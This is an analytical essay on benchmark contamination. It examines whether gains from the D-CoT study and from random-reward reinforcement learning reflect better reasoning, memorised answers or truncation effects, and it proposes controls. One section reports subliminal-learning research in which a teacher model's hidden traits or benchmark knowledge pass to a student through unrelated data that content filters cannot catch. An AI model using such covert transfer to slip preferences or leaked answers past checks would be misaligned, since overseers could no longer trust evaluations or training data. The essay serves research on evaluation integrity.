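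An earlier experiment gives some reason to expect smaller effects in pretraining. *DataComp-LM* (2024), an open project on training data, looked for web pages that contained an MMLU or HellaSwag question with at least one of its answer options. It deleted the matching text and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model, whose performance did not fall. But the search relied on matching text, so any paraphrases would have stayed in the data and could have kept the scores up.

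The three models in the realistic-rate experiment are also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and started close to chance on MuSR. A leading model that already solves most of a benchmark has less room to improve. It may also have learned the relevant method from other sources, in which case duplicates would add little. But larger models can memorise more, so duplicates could raise their scores by more or less than they raised those of the three small models.

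Spiesberger and colleagues showed that Olmo 3's training data contains many semantic duplicates of MBPP tasks and that adding duplicates can raise a score. They did not run the most direct test of how much naturally occurring duplicates raise scores, which would be to train a model with and without them. Their suggestion that growing training sets explain part of the recent progress on benchmarks is therefore still a hypothesis, and they warn against reading their results as proof that the progress is illusory.

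### Is it wrong to cover common tasks in training?

Some researchers would question whether these gains are a problem. A developer may be satisfied with a model trained on every common task, even if it can't handle entirely unfamiliar ones, because users would rarely ask for those. Someone who needs a function to flatten a nested list doesn't care whether the model reasoned it out or had seen a hundred similar functions. On this view, finding duplicates of every MBPP task in the training data is a sign of good coverage.

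Spiesberger and colleagues accept that this is a legitimate aim, but argue that developers should disclose when a test no longer consists of new problems, because people usually assume that it does when they interpret a score. They add that a model that does well by combining familiar examples may get the same benchmark score as one that can generalise, but behave differently on tasks that the training data doesn't cover.

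Whether coverage is a good defence depends on what the benchmark is for. MBPP's exercises resemble tasks that people give models, so learning them is useful in itself. Hardly anyone needs a model to solve MuSR's murder mysteries, which matter only as a sample of a wider ability. A gain on them that doesn't extend beyond the benchmark therefore has almost no practical value.

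## What does training on unrelated domains establish?

Instead of searching for every possible duplicate, a developer can use domain separation, which means training a model on subjects the benchmark doesn't cover. If the model does better at chemistry after training on supply chains and server failures, the training data probably didn't give away the answers. In *D-COT*, Shunsuke Ubukata of Toyo University used this approach to train Qwen3-8B on about 5,000 examples. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 43.03% to 52.93%, which Ubukata attributes to better-structured reasoning.

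The choice of topics makes leaked answers an unlikely cause of the gain. But nearly a third of the original model's responses contained no usable answer, probably because many hit a token limit, and the trained model writes much shorter responses. That difference could account for most of the gain, and perhaps all.

### How D-CoT teaches a reasoning structure

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Small models that learn from the long chains of larger ones often drift, or keep recalculating after they have found the right answer. Ubukata designed disciplined chain of thought (D-CoT) to prevent this "overthinking". He cites a finding that accuracy rises and then falls as the chain gets longer, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. If each step is right 98% of the time and every step has to be right, a 20-step solution succeeds 67% of the time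 and a 60-step solution 30%.

In the D-CoT training examples, control tags divide the reasoning into three modes. A "low temperature" tag introduces facts and constraints, a "mid" tag introduces calculations and routine steps, and a "high" tag introduces creative ideas and other points of view. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. In some test runs, a program changed the actual temperature to match the current tag, but this made little difference to the scores.

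A larger model from the same family, Qwen3-235B, wrote the examples. Ubukata first had it write about topics similar to those in MMLU-Pro and GPQA, but it reproduced content close to the benchmarks. *D-COT* gives no figures for how often this happened. Ubukata then switched to seven practical domains that academic benchmarks rarely cover: running old IT systems, office politics, DIY engineering, supply chains, complying with regulations, responding to cyberattacks and handling crises at events.

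Each example starts with a request that has realistic constraints, such as a zero budget or a server that nobody may restart. The teacher wrote a good response and a flawed one, each with a plan. The flawed responses read well but contain one serious error. Some leave out the tags or propose creative solutions before establishing the facts. Others get the content wrong, such as by sending people close to live power lines. The 119 scenarios, 5 task templates and 31 types of flaw allow 18,445 combinations, and the teacher wrote examples for 5,181 of them.

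Ubukata trained the model on these pairs with odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). ORPO raises the probability of the good response, as supervised fine-tuning does, and also raises its odds relative to those of the flawed response. The odds of a response with probability p are p/(1 − p). The training used LoRA, as did the duplicate experiments in the previous section.

### What the filter checked

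Before training, Ubukata removed every example that shared a 13-gram with a benchmark question or had an all-mpnet-base-v2 cosine similarity above 0.55 to one. The filter removed 102 of the 5,181 examples because of MMLU-Pro and none because of GPQA Diamond, leaving 5,079. All 102 exceeded the similarity threshold, so the 13-gram rule removed nothing further.

Histograms of the similarity scores peak at about 0.35 for MMLU-Pro and 0.15 for GPQA Diamond. Ubukata takes these low values to confirm that the training domains are well separated from the benchmarks. But a low peak does not rule out a few close matches, and Ubukata did not calibrate the threshold.

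Benchmark size may also explain some of the difference between 102 removals and none. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, roughly 60 times as many as GPQA Diamond's 198, and a larger benchmark produces more chance matches.

*D-COT* doesn't specify what its histograms show, so the number of questions may also affect the peaks. If the histograms include a score for every example-question pair, extra questions wouldn't move the peak, and the whole gap would reflect subject matter. If they include only each example's highest score, the larger benchmark would peak at a higher score even if its questions were equally unrelated.

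A rough calculation gives the size of this second effect. Suppose the similarities between one example and unrelated questions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.08. The highest of 198 scores would typically be about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 12,000 about 3.9. The larger benchmark's highest score would then be about 0.09 higher, nearly half of the observed gap.

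Ubukata also doesn't state which part of each example went into the embedding model. Ubukata published the data in *D-CoT-datasets*, under the username gitpullpull, and the cleaned file is 46.6 MB. If it holds all 5,079 examples, they average about 9,000 characters each, but the embedding model accepts only about 2,000. If the filter embedded whole examples, it would have cut off more than three-quarters of the text. If it embedded only the requests, it would never have compared the teacher's responses with the benchmarks. Either way, a reworded test question near the end of a response would have passed the filter.

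The filter is therefore weak evidence that the data are clean. The choice of topics is better evidence.

### Could the examples have given away answers?

To credit the gain to reasoning, Ubukata needs four premises:

1. No training example duplicates a test question.
2. The examples teach no facts that help with the test.
3. Nothing else about the training or the scoring raises the score.
4. The base model had no stored answers that the training made easier to retrieve.

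Choosing unrelated training topics supports the first two premises. It does nothing to rule out that the base model had already stored the answers, a possibility the next section examines.

Duplicates are a very unlikely cause of the GPQA Diamond gain. An office-politics scenario could hardly contain the solution to an organic chemistry problem, whatever the cosine similarity between them. Duplicates are more plausible for MMLU-Pro, where a logistics scenario might use the same formula as a business question. But accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose by 9.07 percentage points, or about 1,090 questions, and the training examples cover only 119 scenarios. A few duplicates may remain, but they couldn't account for a gain of that size.

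It is harder to rule out that the training taught facts useful for MMLU-Pro, because the benchmark's questions on law, business, engineering and computer science overlap with the training domains of regulatory compliance, DIY engineering and cybersecurity. Ubukata discusses one MMLU-Pro question about discounting a promissory note, a topic fairly close to corporate life. The training also rewards correct content directly, because some of the flawed responses invent compliance rules or ignore network delays. A model that learns to avoid these errors learns something about the domains as well as how to organise its reasoning.

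Scores by subject would help show whether useful facts or better reasoning caused the gain, but *D-COT* reports only the overall MMLU-Pro score. A gain from useful facts should be largest in law, business and computer science, while better reasoning should also help in subjects such as physics. GPQA Diamond is a cleaner test of the second premise because its questions are about biology, physics and chemistry.

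### Answers that came too late

The third premise is the weakest. Ubukata limited responses on GPQA Diamond to 8,196 tokens and ran the test five times, for a total of 990 responses per condition. A program searched each response for the chosen option. The null rate is the share of responses in which the program found no valid answer, and these count as wrong.

The base model's null rate was 30.91%, and the trained model's was 3.54%. The base model's responses averaged 5,875 tokens, so many presumably reached the limit. The trained model's responses averaged 2,153 tokens.

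The table gives the results in percent, along with two additional scores. One excludes null responses, and the other counts each null response as 25%, the expected score for guessing among four options. Only the custom prompt requires the control tags.

| Model | Prompt | Temperature | Accuracy | Null rate | Accuracy without nulls | Accuracy with 25% credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Standard | Fixed | 43.0 | 30.9 | 62.3 | 50.8 |
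| Base | Custom | Fixed | 45.1 | 24.4 | 59.6 | 51.2 |
| D-CoT | Standard | Fixed | 52.8 | 4.2 | 55.2 | 53.9 |
| D-CoT | Custom | Fixed | 51.4 | 1.8 | 52.4 | 51.9 |
| D-CoT | Custom | Set by tag | 52.9 | 3.5 | 54.9 | 53.8 |

The base model was right on about 62% of the questions it answered, and the trained model on about 55%. These figures cover different sets of questions. The trained model answered nearly every question, while the base model probably ran out of tokens most often on hard ones, so the questions it did answer were easier than average. The trained model's lower figure therefore doesn't mean that training made its reasoning worse.

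Ubukata introduced the 25% credit to deal with this problem. Under that rule, the base model's score rises to 50.76% and the best trained model's to 53.81%, so the gain shrinks from 9.9 points to about 3.1. However, *D-COT* reports 54.47% for the trained model, which implies a gain of 3.7 points and would require a null rate of about 6.2%, not 3.54%. The reported score for the other D-CoT run with the custom prompt is also too high, at 53.27% where the rule gives 51.87%. The base model's scores and the remaining D-CoT score follow the rule.

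The headline comparison changes the prompt as well as the model. The gain after the credit is still 3.1 points when both models receive the standard prompt, but only 0.7 when both receive the custom prompt at a fixed temperature.

Even the smaller gain depends on how much credit an unfinished response deserves. A model that has worked on a problem for 8,000 tokens may have ruled out some of the options, or found the answer and kept checking it. If both models got 36% of their null responses right instead of 25%, the headline gain would disappear.

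The base model can probably do much better than that. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B scores 62.0% on GPQA Diamond with a limit of 32,768 tokens, averaged over ten responses per question. The sampling settings match those of Ubukata's fixed-temperature runs. If the higher token limit didn't change the responses that the base model had already finished, the model would have to answer about 61% of the null ones correctly to reach 62.0% overall.

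A larger token limit would help the trained model much less, because it already finishes nearly all its responses. Even if every null response became a correct answer, its score would rise only to 56.5%. The base model would therefore probably outscore it if both had 32,768 tokens. This comparison is approximate, because the two evaluations may use different prompts and answer extraction. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that overthinking made Qwen3-8B less accurate on these questions. The long chains of thought used many tokens, but they seem to have improved accuracy on average.

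Chance could also explain a gain of 3.1 points. With 198 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of up to about 3.5 percentage points. Running the test five times reduces the randomness in the responses, but not the error from having so few questions. The difference between two independent scores would have a standard error of about 5 points. Testing both models on the same questions usually makes the comparison more precise, but even if it halved that error, 3.1 points would be little more than one standard error from zero.

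### The MMLU-Pro gain

The gain on MMLU-Pro, from 55.66% to 64.73%, is too large to be due to chance, because the standard error with 12,000 questions is only about half a point. But truncation could explain it. Ubukata limited responses to 2,048 tokens for this test, and the base model's responses averaged 1,742. An average that close to the limit means at least 44% of the responses were longer than 1,500 tokens. *D-COT* doesn't report a null rate for MMLU-Pro, so readers can't apply the same correction to its table.

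In Ubukata's example of overthinking, a conventionally distilled model reaches the right answer to the promissory note question but keeps recalculating until it runs out of tokens, and is marked wrong. With a larger token limit, it might well have ended on that answer.

Shorter responses didn't always score higher. The trained model averaged 1,199 tokens and scored 62.92% with the custom prompt, but averaged 1,496 tokens and scored 64.73% with the standard prompt. Apparently, some of the extra working helped, or the tags themselves interfered, as Ubukata suggests.

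Learning to finish sooner is useful in itself. The trained model scored about 53% on GPQA Diamond with roughly 2,150 tokens per response. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists 39.3% for Qwen3-8B without its usual thinking stage. Anyone who pays by the token or runs a model on a small device might gladly accept the trained model's score at that response length. Training on crisis management also taught the model to finish sooner on science questions. But a model that finishes more answers within a token limit doesn't necessarily reason more accurately, and its score under a tight limit depends on both how often it finishes and how accurately it reasons.

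### Can unrelated text carry a teacher's traits?

Domain separation also assumes that text about logistics carries no information about a science test. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, which makes this less certain. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the usual experiment. A teacher model, told that it loves owls, continues short sequences of numbers. A student model trains on the numbers and then often names owls when asked about animals. The training data don't mention animals, so neither an n-gram check nor an embedding check would find anything to remove.

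Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that had started from different random weights. According to their theory, if the student begins with the same weights the teacher had before acquiring its preference, training on the teacher's outputs tends to move the student in the same direction the teacher moved, even when the outputs are about something else. D-CoT doesn't meet this condition, because Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B differ in size and so can't have started from the same weights.

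More recent experiments suggest that a shared starting point strengthens the effect but isn't essential. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) trained tens of thousands of small student models on number sequences and compared each one with controls that had learned from an unbiased teacher. It then examined the students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control.

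| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median rise in the target animal's probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models occurred in these tests, but it was rare and weak. Most of the experiments used models with 160 million parameters, so the figures may not apply to larger ones.

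Researchers also disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it was strongest when LoRA's set of added weights was of intermediate size, and vanished when they trained all of a model's weights. Tang and colleagues, however, observed transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model. D-CoT used LoRA, so this dispute doesn't rule out the effect there. Nief, Fu and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the prompt. In one case, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one, against a baseline of 8.9%.

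In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested a case much closer to benchmark contamination than a preference for owls. They trained teacher models on GPQA questions, including the test questions, and had them generate 3,000 number sequences. Four student models trained on the numbers improved on GPQA Diamond by an average of 3.17 points. Two of the students were smaller than their teachers.

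The control makes the GPQA result much less striking. When the teacher had never trained on GPQA, number sequences still raised the smallest student's score from 26.26% to 28.28%, compared with 29.80% for the GPQA-trained teacher. The difference is 1.5 points, or three of 198 questions, and most of the experiments used a single training run.

Results on ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions, are harder to dismiss. Training on number sequences from a teacher trained on ARC's training questions, but not its test questions, raised the same student's score from 50.00% to 56.31%. Sequences from an untrained teacher lowered it to 47.44%. The student therefore seems to have gained some general skill at such questions rather than leaked answers. This still makes it hard to credit a gain to the reasoning in training data, because the number sequences contain no reasoning about science.

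Ordinary text may transmit more. In one test, the teachers answered 3,000 general questions from a public dataset. Training on the GPQA-trained teacher's answers raised the smallest student's GPQA Diamond score by 5.05 points, while training on answers from the teacher not trained on GPQA didn't raise it. *Data Laundering* (2024), an earlier study, used a similar design, training a teacher on GPQA Diamond and a student on medical and reading-comprehension questions. In both cases, though, the text could also have contained relevant facts.

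It is hard to say how much of this applies to D-CoT. Qwen3-235B had reproduced benchmark-like content in Ubukata's early experiments, so it may well have known some of the test material. But unlike the teachers in Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, it had not just been trained intensively on GPQA. The student, Qwen3-8B, had also learned from this family of teachers before. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, its developers trained it on the outputs of larger models, then adjusted its token probabilities to match those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B. Another 5,079 examples probably added little to any hidden influence it had already received. Truncation is a much more likely cause of the gain, but no content filter could rule out subliminal learning.

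### Controls that would strengthen the design

The easiest control is for Ubukata to retest the existing models with a larger token limit, such as 32,768, and report the null rate for both benchmarks. If the trained model reasons more accurately, it should keep its lead when both models have room to finish. If it only finishes sooner, its lead should disappear or reverse.

The original limit could also stay in place if every response had to end with an answer. Qwen3 models can already answer from unfinished working. When the working reaches a chosen length, a program stops it and inserts a sentence telling the model to give its solution based on the thinking so far. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* says this ability emerged without specific training. Using this method on the base model would show how often its unfinished working leads to a correct answer, so nobody would have to assume 25%.

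A second control would train the base model on format alone. The examples could be simple questions with brief working and a clearly marked final answer, without control tags or plans. The trained model's responses should be about as long as the D-CoT model's. If this training raised GPQA Diamond accuracy from 43% to 52% under the original limit, the tags and plans could account for at most about one point of the original gain.

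Format training would not test the influence of the domains or the teacher. Another control could do so by having Qwen3-235B answer the same 5,079 requests in its ordinary style, with the same facts and a similar length but without the three modes. The flawed responses in the preference pairs would contain only errors of content. A model trained on these pairs would receive the same domain knowledge as the D-CoT model and much the same hidden influence from the teacher. If the D-CoT model still performed better, that would be good evidence that the reasoning structure itself matters. Repeating both versions with a teacher from another model family would also show whether the gain depends on the relationship between teacher and student.

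These comparisons need more questions than GPQA Diamond has. If the standard error of a difference on its 198 questions is 2.5 points, reducing it to 1 point would take about 1,240 questions. MMLU-Pro has almost ten times that number, enough to also compare the models within many subjects.

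## What if the model had already memorised the benchmark?

A check of new training data can't show what the model already knew before that training. If its pretraining data contained a benchmark's questions and answers, later training on any subject could make it better at retrieving them. A developer could therefore train on clean data, such as the supply-chain scenarios in *D-COT*, and still get a gain from leaked knowledge.

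Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 40 of 100 test questions but gives only 20 of them, because it often starts a long calculation instead and makes a mistake. If training on an unrelated subject leads it to give 36 of the 40, its score rises by 16 points even though its reasoning hasn't improved.

Elicitation is training that makes a model use abilities or memories it already had. It is hard to tell which of the two a gain came from. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers rewarded a model at random, so the rewards couldn't teach it anything about the right answers.

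### Training with random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) applied RLVR to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, but replaced the usual answer check with weaker or meaningless ones. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | Which responses earned it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Those with the right answer | 29.1 |
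| Majority vote | Those that matched the base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that matched a wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all responses, chosen by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards produced. Llama and OLMo 2 models showed no such gain from random rewards, and their scores mostly stayed flat or fell.

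Random rewards can still change a model because of how the training method, GRPO, works. The model writes several responses to each question, and GRPO makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. With random rewards, these changes cancel out on average. But GRPO also has a clipping rule, which stops raising or lowering a token's probability once it has changed by more than about 20% in one update. A token with a probability of 40% reaches the upper limit at 48%. For a token at 90%, the upper limit would be 108%, which it can never reach, so only its downward changes are clipped. In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues argue that this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

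Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and performance often improved with clipping turned off. The mechanism is therefore unsettled, but the rewards can't have supplied the answers. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that replacing the answer key with any other key would leave the distribution of training runs unchanged.

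Shao and colleagues think that random rewards mainly elicited what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python as part of its working but can't run it. Before training, 65% of the model's responses contained Python code, and those were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%.

An experiment without training supports this explanation. When the researchers made every response begin with a sentence proposing to use Python, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. But code reasoning can't explain all of the gains, because withholding rewards from responses that contained Python removed the gain from format rewards but not the MATH-500 gain from incorrect rewards.

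### Can the model finish the question?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that the random rewards had instead helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers. To look for memorised questions, they cut each benchmark question short, had the model continue the text, and measured two things:

- **Partial-prompt completion rate** is the share of questions for which the model reproduces the missing text exactly. The researchers also measured partial matches with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.
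- **Partial-prompt answer accuracy** is the share of questions for which the continuation contains the right answer, even though the model received only part of the question.

One MATH-500 question begins, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only these words, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the original question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then gave the right answer, 7. From the same words, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a different question, about divisors.

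The table gives results in percent when the models received the first 60% of each question.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: exact completion | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: right answer | Llama-3.1-8B: exact completion | Llama-3.1-8B: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 43.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
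| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The completion rates are strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained many MATH-500 questions. A model that was merely good at mathematics could guess some endings, but not the exact wording of more than half of them. It would also have had some success with the newer tests, AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench.

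The answer accuracy is harder to interpret, because Llama-3.1-8B scored only 1.6% on MATH-500 even with the complete questions, which makes it a poor comparison. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was further trained to follow instructions, scored 43.6% with complete questions and 15.0% with the first 60% of each question. Some questions therefore seem to be answerable without their endings, or to have endings that are easy to guess. But removing the last 40% of each question reduced this model's accuracy by about two-thirds, while it reduced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's by only about a quarter, from 72.2% to 53.6%.

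A low completion rate doesn't show that a model is uncontaminated. Like n-gram matching, the completion test can miss content the model learned from paraphrases or translations.

Later training can also hide memorisation from this test. Qwen3-8B-Base, which has had only pretraining, completed 32.0% of the MATH-500 questions exactly, while the finished Qwen3-8B completed 5.8%. The finished model probably retains most of what the base model memorised, but it may be more likely to answer an unfinished question than to continue its text. Researchers should therefore test the earliest version of a model they can get, as well as the one they plan to train.

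### Random rewards on new arithmetic problems

Even if a model has memorised a benchmark, training may raise its score for another reason. So Wu and colleagues repeated the random-reward experiment on problems the model couldn't have seen.

Their generator, RandomCalculation, starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100, along with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. To make a longer expression, it joins two shorter ones with a randomly chosen addition, subtraction, multiplication or division sign. For example, dividing 90 − 6 by 3² + 5 gives the three-step problem (90 − 6) ÷ (3² + 5), which equals 6. The researchers generated 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps.

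Most answers are long decimals, so a model would rarely earn a reward that required an exact match. The researchers instead used a reward that depends on how close the model's answer a is to the true answer b:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 8,586, an answer off by 0.4 earns 0.80, and one off by 10 still earns 0.50.

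Wu and colleagues ran separate experiments on 5-step and 10-step problems, each time training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and testing it on the other 300. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily until its average reward exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the base model. With random rewards, it improved slightly and erratically on 5-step problems, and this small benefit faded on 10-step ones. With inverted rewards, its performance collapsed.

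"Reasoning or Memorization?" concludes that memorisation was the main cause of the MATH-500 gains, because random rewards should also have helped on new problems if Qwen's mathematical ability were the cause. But the new problems were generated arithmetic, which differs from competition mathematics in more than its absence from the training data. A competition problem requires the model to interpret a description and choose a method, so a change of method, such as switching to code, can make a large difference. A RandomCalculation problem specifies every operation, and the model mainly has to carry them out accurately. Random rewards could therefore bring out useful habits on MATH-500 and have little effect on RandomCalculation, even if Qwen had memorised neither.

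Wu and colleagues also compared the model's responses before and after training with random rewards. The responses to MATH-500 questions were much more alike (ROUGE-L score of 0.60) than those to either set of arithmetic problems (0.25 for both). This is only weak evidence that the model had memorised MATH-500. In a long calculation, one different digit changes every result that depends on it, so two attempts can share little text even if they use the same method.

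### Signs of retrieval inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for evidence of memory retrieval inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They first measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For an answer Y of T tokens and a question X:

PPL(Y | X) = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(yₜ | X, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

If the model gives every token of the answer a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If it gives each one 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25.

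As the model trained with rewards for incorrect answers, its perplexity on the correct MATH-500 answers fell, but its perplexity on the question text rose. In Llama and OLMo 2 models, both rose. On LiveMathBench, the answers' perplexity stayed high. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning a shortcut from questions to memorised answers, while its general ability to model language got worse.

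The fall in answer perplexity is the more informative half of this result. RLVR trains a model on its responses, not on the questions, so its predictions of question text may get worse regardless of what it learns. Answer perplexity measures how well the model predicts an answer directly from the question, without any working. A fall therefore suggests a stored answer, although greater familiarity with the format of answers could also contribute.

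Yan and colleagues then tried to locate the shortcut within the model's 28 layers, which process text in sequence. They copied internal activations from the trained model into the base model to measure how much each layer contributed to the new correct answers. They concluded that layers 18–20 trigger the retrieval of a memorised answer, and that later layers, starting with 21 and 22, adapt the model's internal representations to it.

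To test this, they restored parts of the trained model to their original weights and measured accuracy on questions they classed as leaked. Restoring layers 18–20 lowered accuracy from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% on MinervaMath. Restoring layers 21–22 had a smaller effect, of 6 and 10 points respectively. Accuracy hardly changed on questions the model had answered correctly both before and after training.

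These layers clearly matter for the questions whose answers changed, but it is less clear that they store or retrieve leaked answers. Yan and colleagues classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This group would also include questions the model could now solve because it had learned a better method, so the classification assumes part of what the experiment is meant to show.

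Other results cast doubt on the classification. The researchers selected the supposedly leaked MATH-500 questions because the base model got them wrong, but it answered 78% of them correctly in the restoration tests. Different prompts or sampling settings may explain the discrepancy, but it means the base model could already solve most of these questions. MinervaMath is also a doubtful example of a contaminated benchmark. In Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.4% of MinervaMath questions exactly, about the same as for the clean LiveMathBench.

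A more selective test gives a rough idea of how much of the gain depends on the shortcut. Yan and colleagues trained a detector to recognise leaked questions from activity in layer 19. Whenever it flagged a question, they weakened 50 of that layer's neurons. The detector flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had newly answered correctly, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong. It flagged no questions in LiveMathBench or AIME 2025.

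Those 19 questions are worth 3.8 percentage points on MATH-500, far less than the gains Shao and colleagues report. Memory may contribute more than this, since the intervention only weakened some neurons and the model may store answers in several places. But the test links only a modest part of the gain to the proposed shortcut.

The evidence of memorisation is weaker for Qwen3-8B, the model used in *D-COT*. Yan and colleagues found that it could complete some MATH-500 questions and that it improved after training with incorrect rewards. However, the training increased its completions less clearly than Qwen2.5-Math-7B's, and the copying experiment didn't show the same pattern across its layers. All these tests used mathematics problems, so they don't directly show whether Qwen3-8B had memorised GPQA or MMLU-Pro.

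### Gains without memorised answers

Changing the prompt format can raise Qwen's score as much as training with random rewards. Chat models receive text in a template with markers that separate the user's request from the model's reply. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had little exposure to this template, and scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with it and 72.2% without it. Shao and colleagues' model scored 70.8% after training with random rewards, so removing the template without that training would have been at least as effective. Their model trained with correct rewards scored 78.5%, which is harder to explain by format alone.

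In Wu and colleagues' results, the template also affects scores on new tests. Removing it raised accuracy, averaged over 16 attempts per question, from 48.8% to 68.5% on MATH-500, from 5.8% to 9.5% on LiveMathBench, and from 3.5% to 6.9% on AIME 2025. The relative improvement was larger on the two newer tests, which is hard to attribute to memorised answers. However, scores on those two tests are very low, and AIME 2025 has only 30 problems.

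Prompt format can also affect how often a model recalls memorised answers. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer 53.6% of the time without the template and 20.2% with it. Plain text is probably closer to the web pages from which the model learned the questions, so removing the template may elicit memorised answers as well as better working.

The small gains on LiveMathBench after training with meaningless rewards also point to elicitation. Yan and colleagues report that the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, and suggest that it had adopted a better format or begun to use abilities it already had. If that can happen on a clean benchmark, it probably also accounts for some of the gain on MATH-500.

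In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) challenge the memory account more directly. They looked for tasks that a model could already do fairly well but hadn't memorised. One was the Operation category of KOR-Bench, a reasoning test designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B could complete any of its questions exactly when given only part of the text. Yet training with random rewards raised Qwen's score from 27.2% to 53.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 60.4% to 69.2%.

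Correct rewards did much better, raising the scores to 82.4% and 76.0%. On most tasks that were initially hard for the models, random rewards had little effect or made performance worse. The results in *Mirage or Method?* suggest that random rewards can bring out an ability the model already has, but are a poor way to teach a new one.

Mao and colleagues found even larger gains on newly generated arithmetic word problems, using a version of OLMo 2 saved shortly after the start of mid-training, a late stage of pretraining with more task-focused data. Random rewards raised its average accuracy from 13.5% to about 40%, but results varied widely between runs, with four of the eight reaching 59.0–77.5%. The effect also varied across the twelve mid-training versions tested. Average changes ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, with gains above 10 points in only three versions.

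In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. The best run raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but accuracy never exceeded 23% without it. The training prompts contained no problem to remember or solve, so the model probably learned to use an approach it already associated with mathematics.

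None of this rules out a subtler form of contamination. The word problems were new but in the style of GSM8K, and the mid-training data may have included many similar ones. The model could have learned to solve that type of problem without seeing the test items. Random rewards would then have elicited a narrow skill, like the shallow generalisation that Spiesberger and colleagues observed on MuSR.

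Chen and colleagues' results have a similar limitation. They report that random rewards raised a distilled Llama model's MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% before training became unstable, and argue that contamination can't explain such gains. But they also say that the model's base and teacher both showed signs of contamination on this benchmark.

Several causes most likely contributed to Qwen's gains on MATH-500. The model had memorised many of the questions, but random rewards can also raise scores on questions that a model hasn't memorised. The experiments don't show how much of the gain came from each.

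### What to report about the base model

A study that credits a gain to better reasoning should first show what the base model could already do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and found that most had underestimated their base models. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the base model did in a proper evaluation. A study should therefore report:

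- **The base model's best ordinary score.** Researchers should test it with and without the chat template, with the recommended sampling settings, a few worked examples and enough tokens to finish. They should also report the null rate.
- **Partial-prompt results for each benchmark.** These should include completion rates and answer accuracy, with a recent benchmark and a model from another family for comparison. Results for MATH-500 can't stand in for GPQA, and a low completion rate rules out only memorised wording.
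- **Results over many attempts.** The pass@k score estimates how often at least one of k attempts is right. If c of n attempts at a question are right, it equals 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that is right in 2 of 16 attempts has a pass@8 of 77%, so the answer was already within its reach. This doesn't reveal whether the answer came from skill or memory, but it does help to separate elicitation from a new ability.
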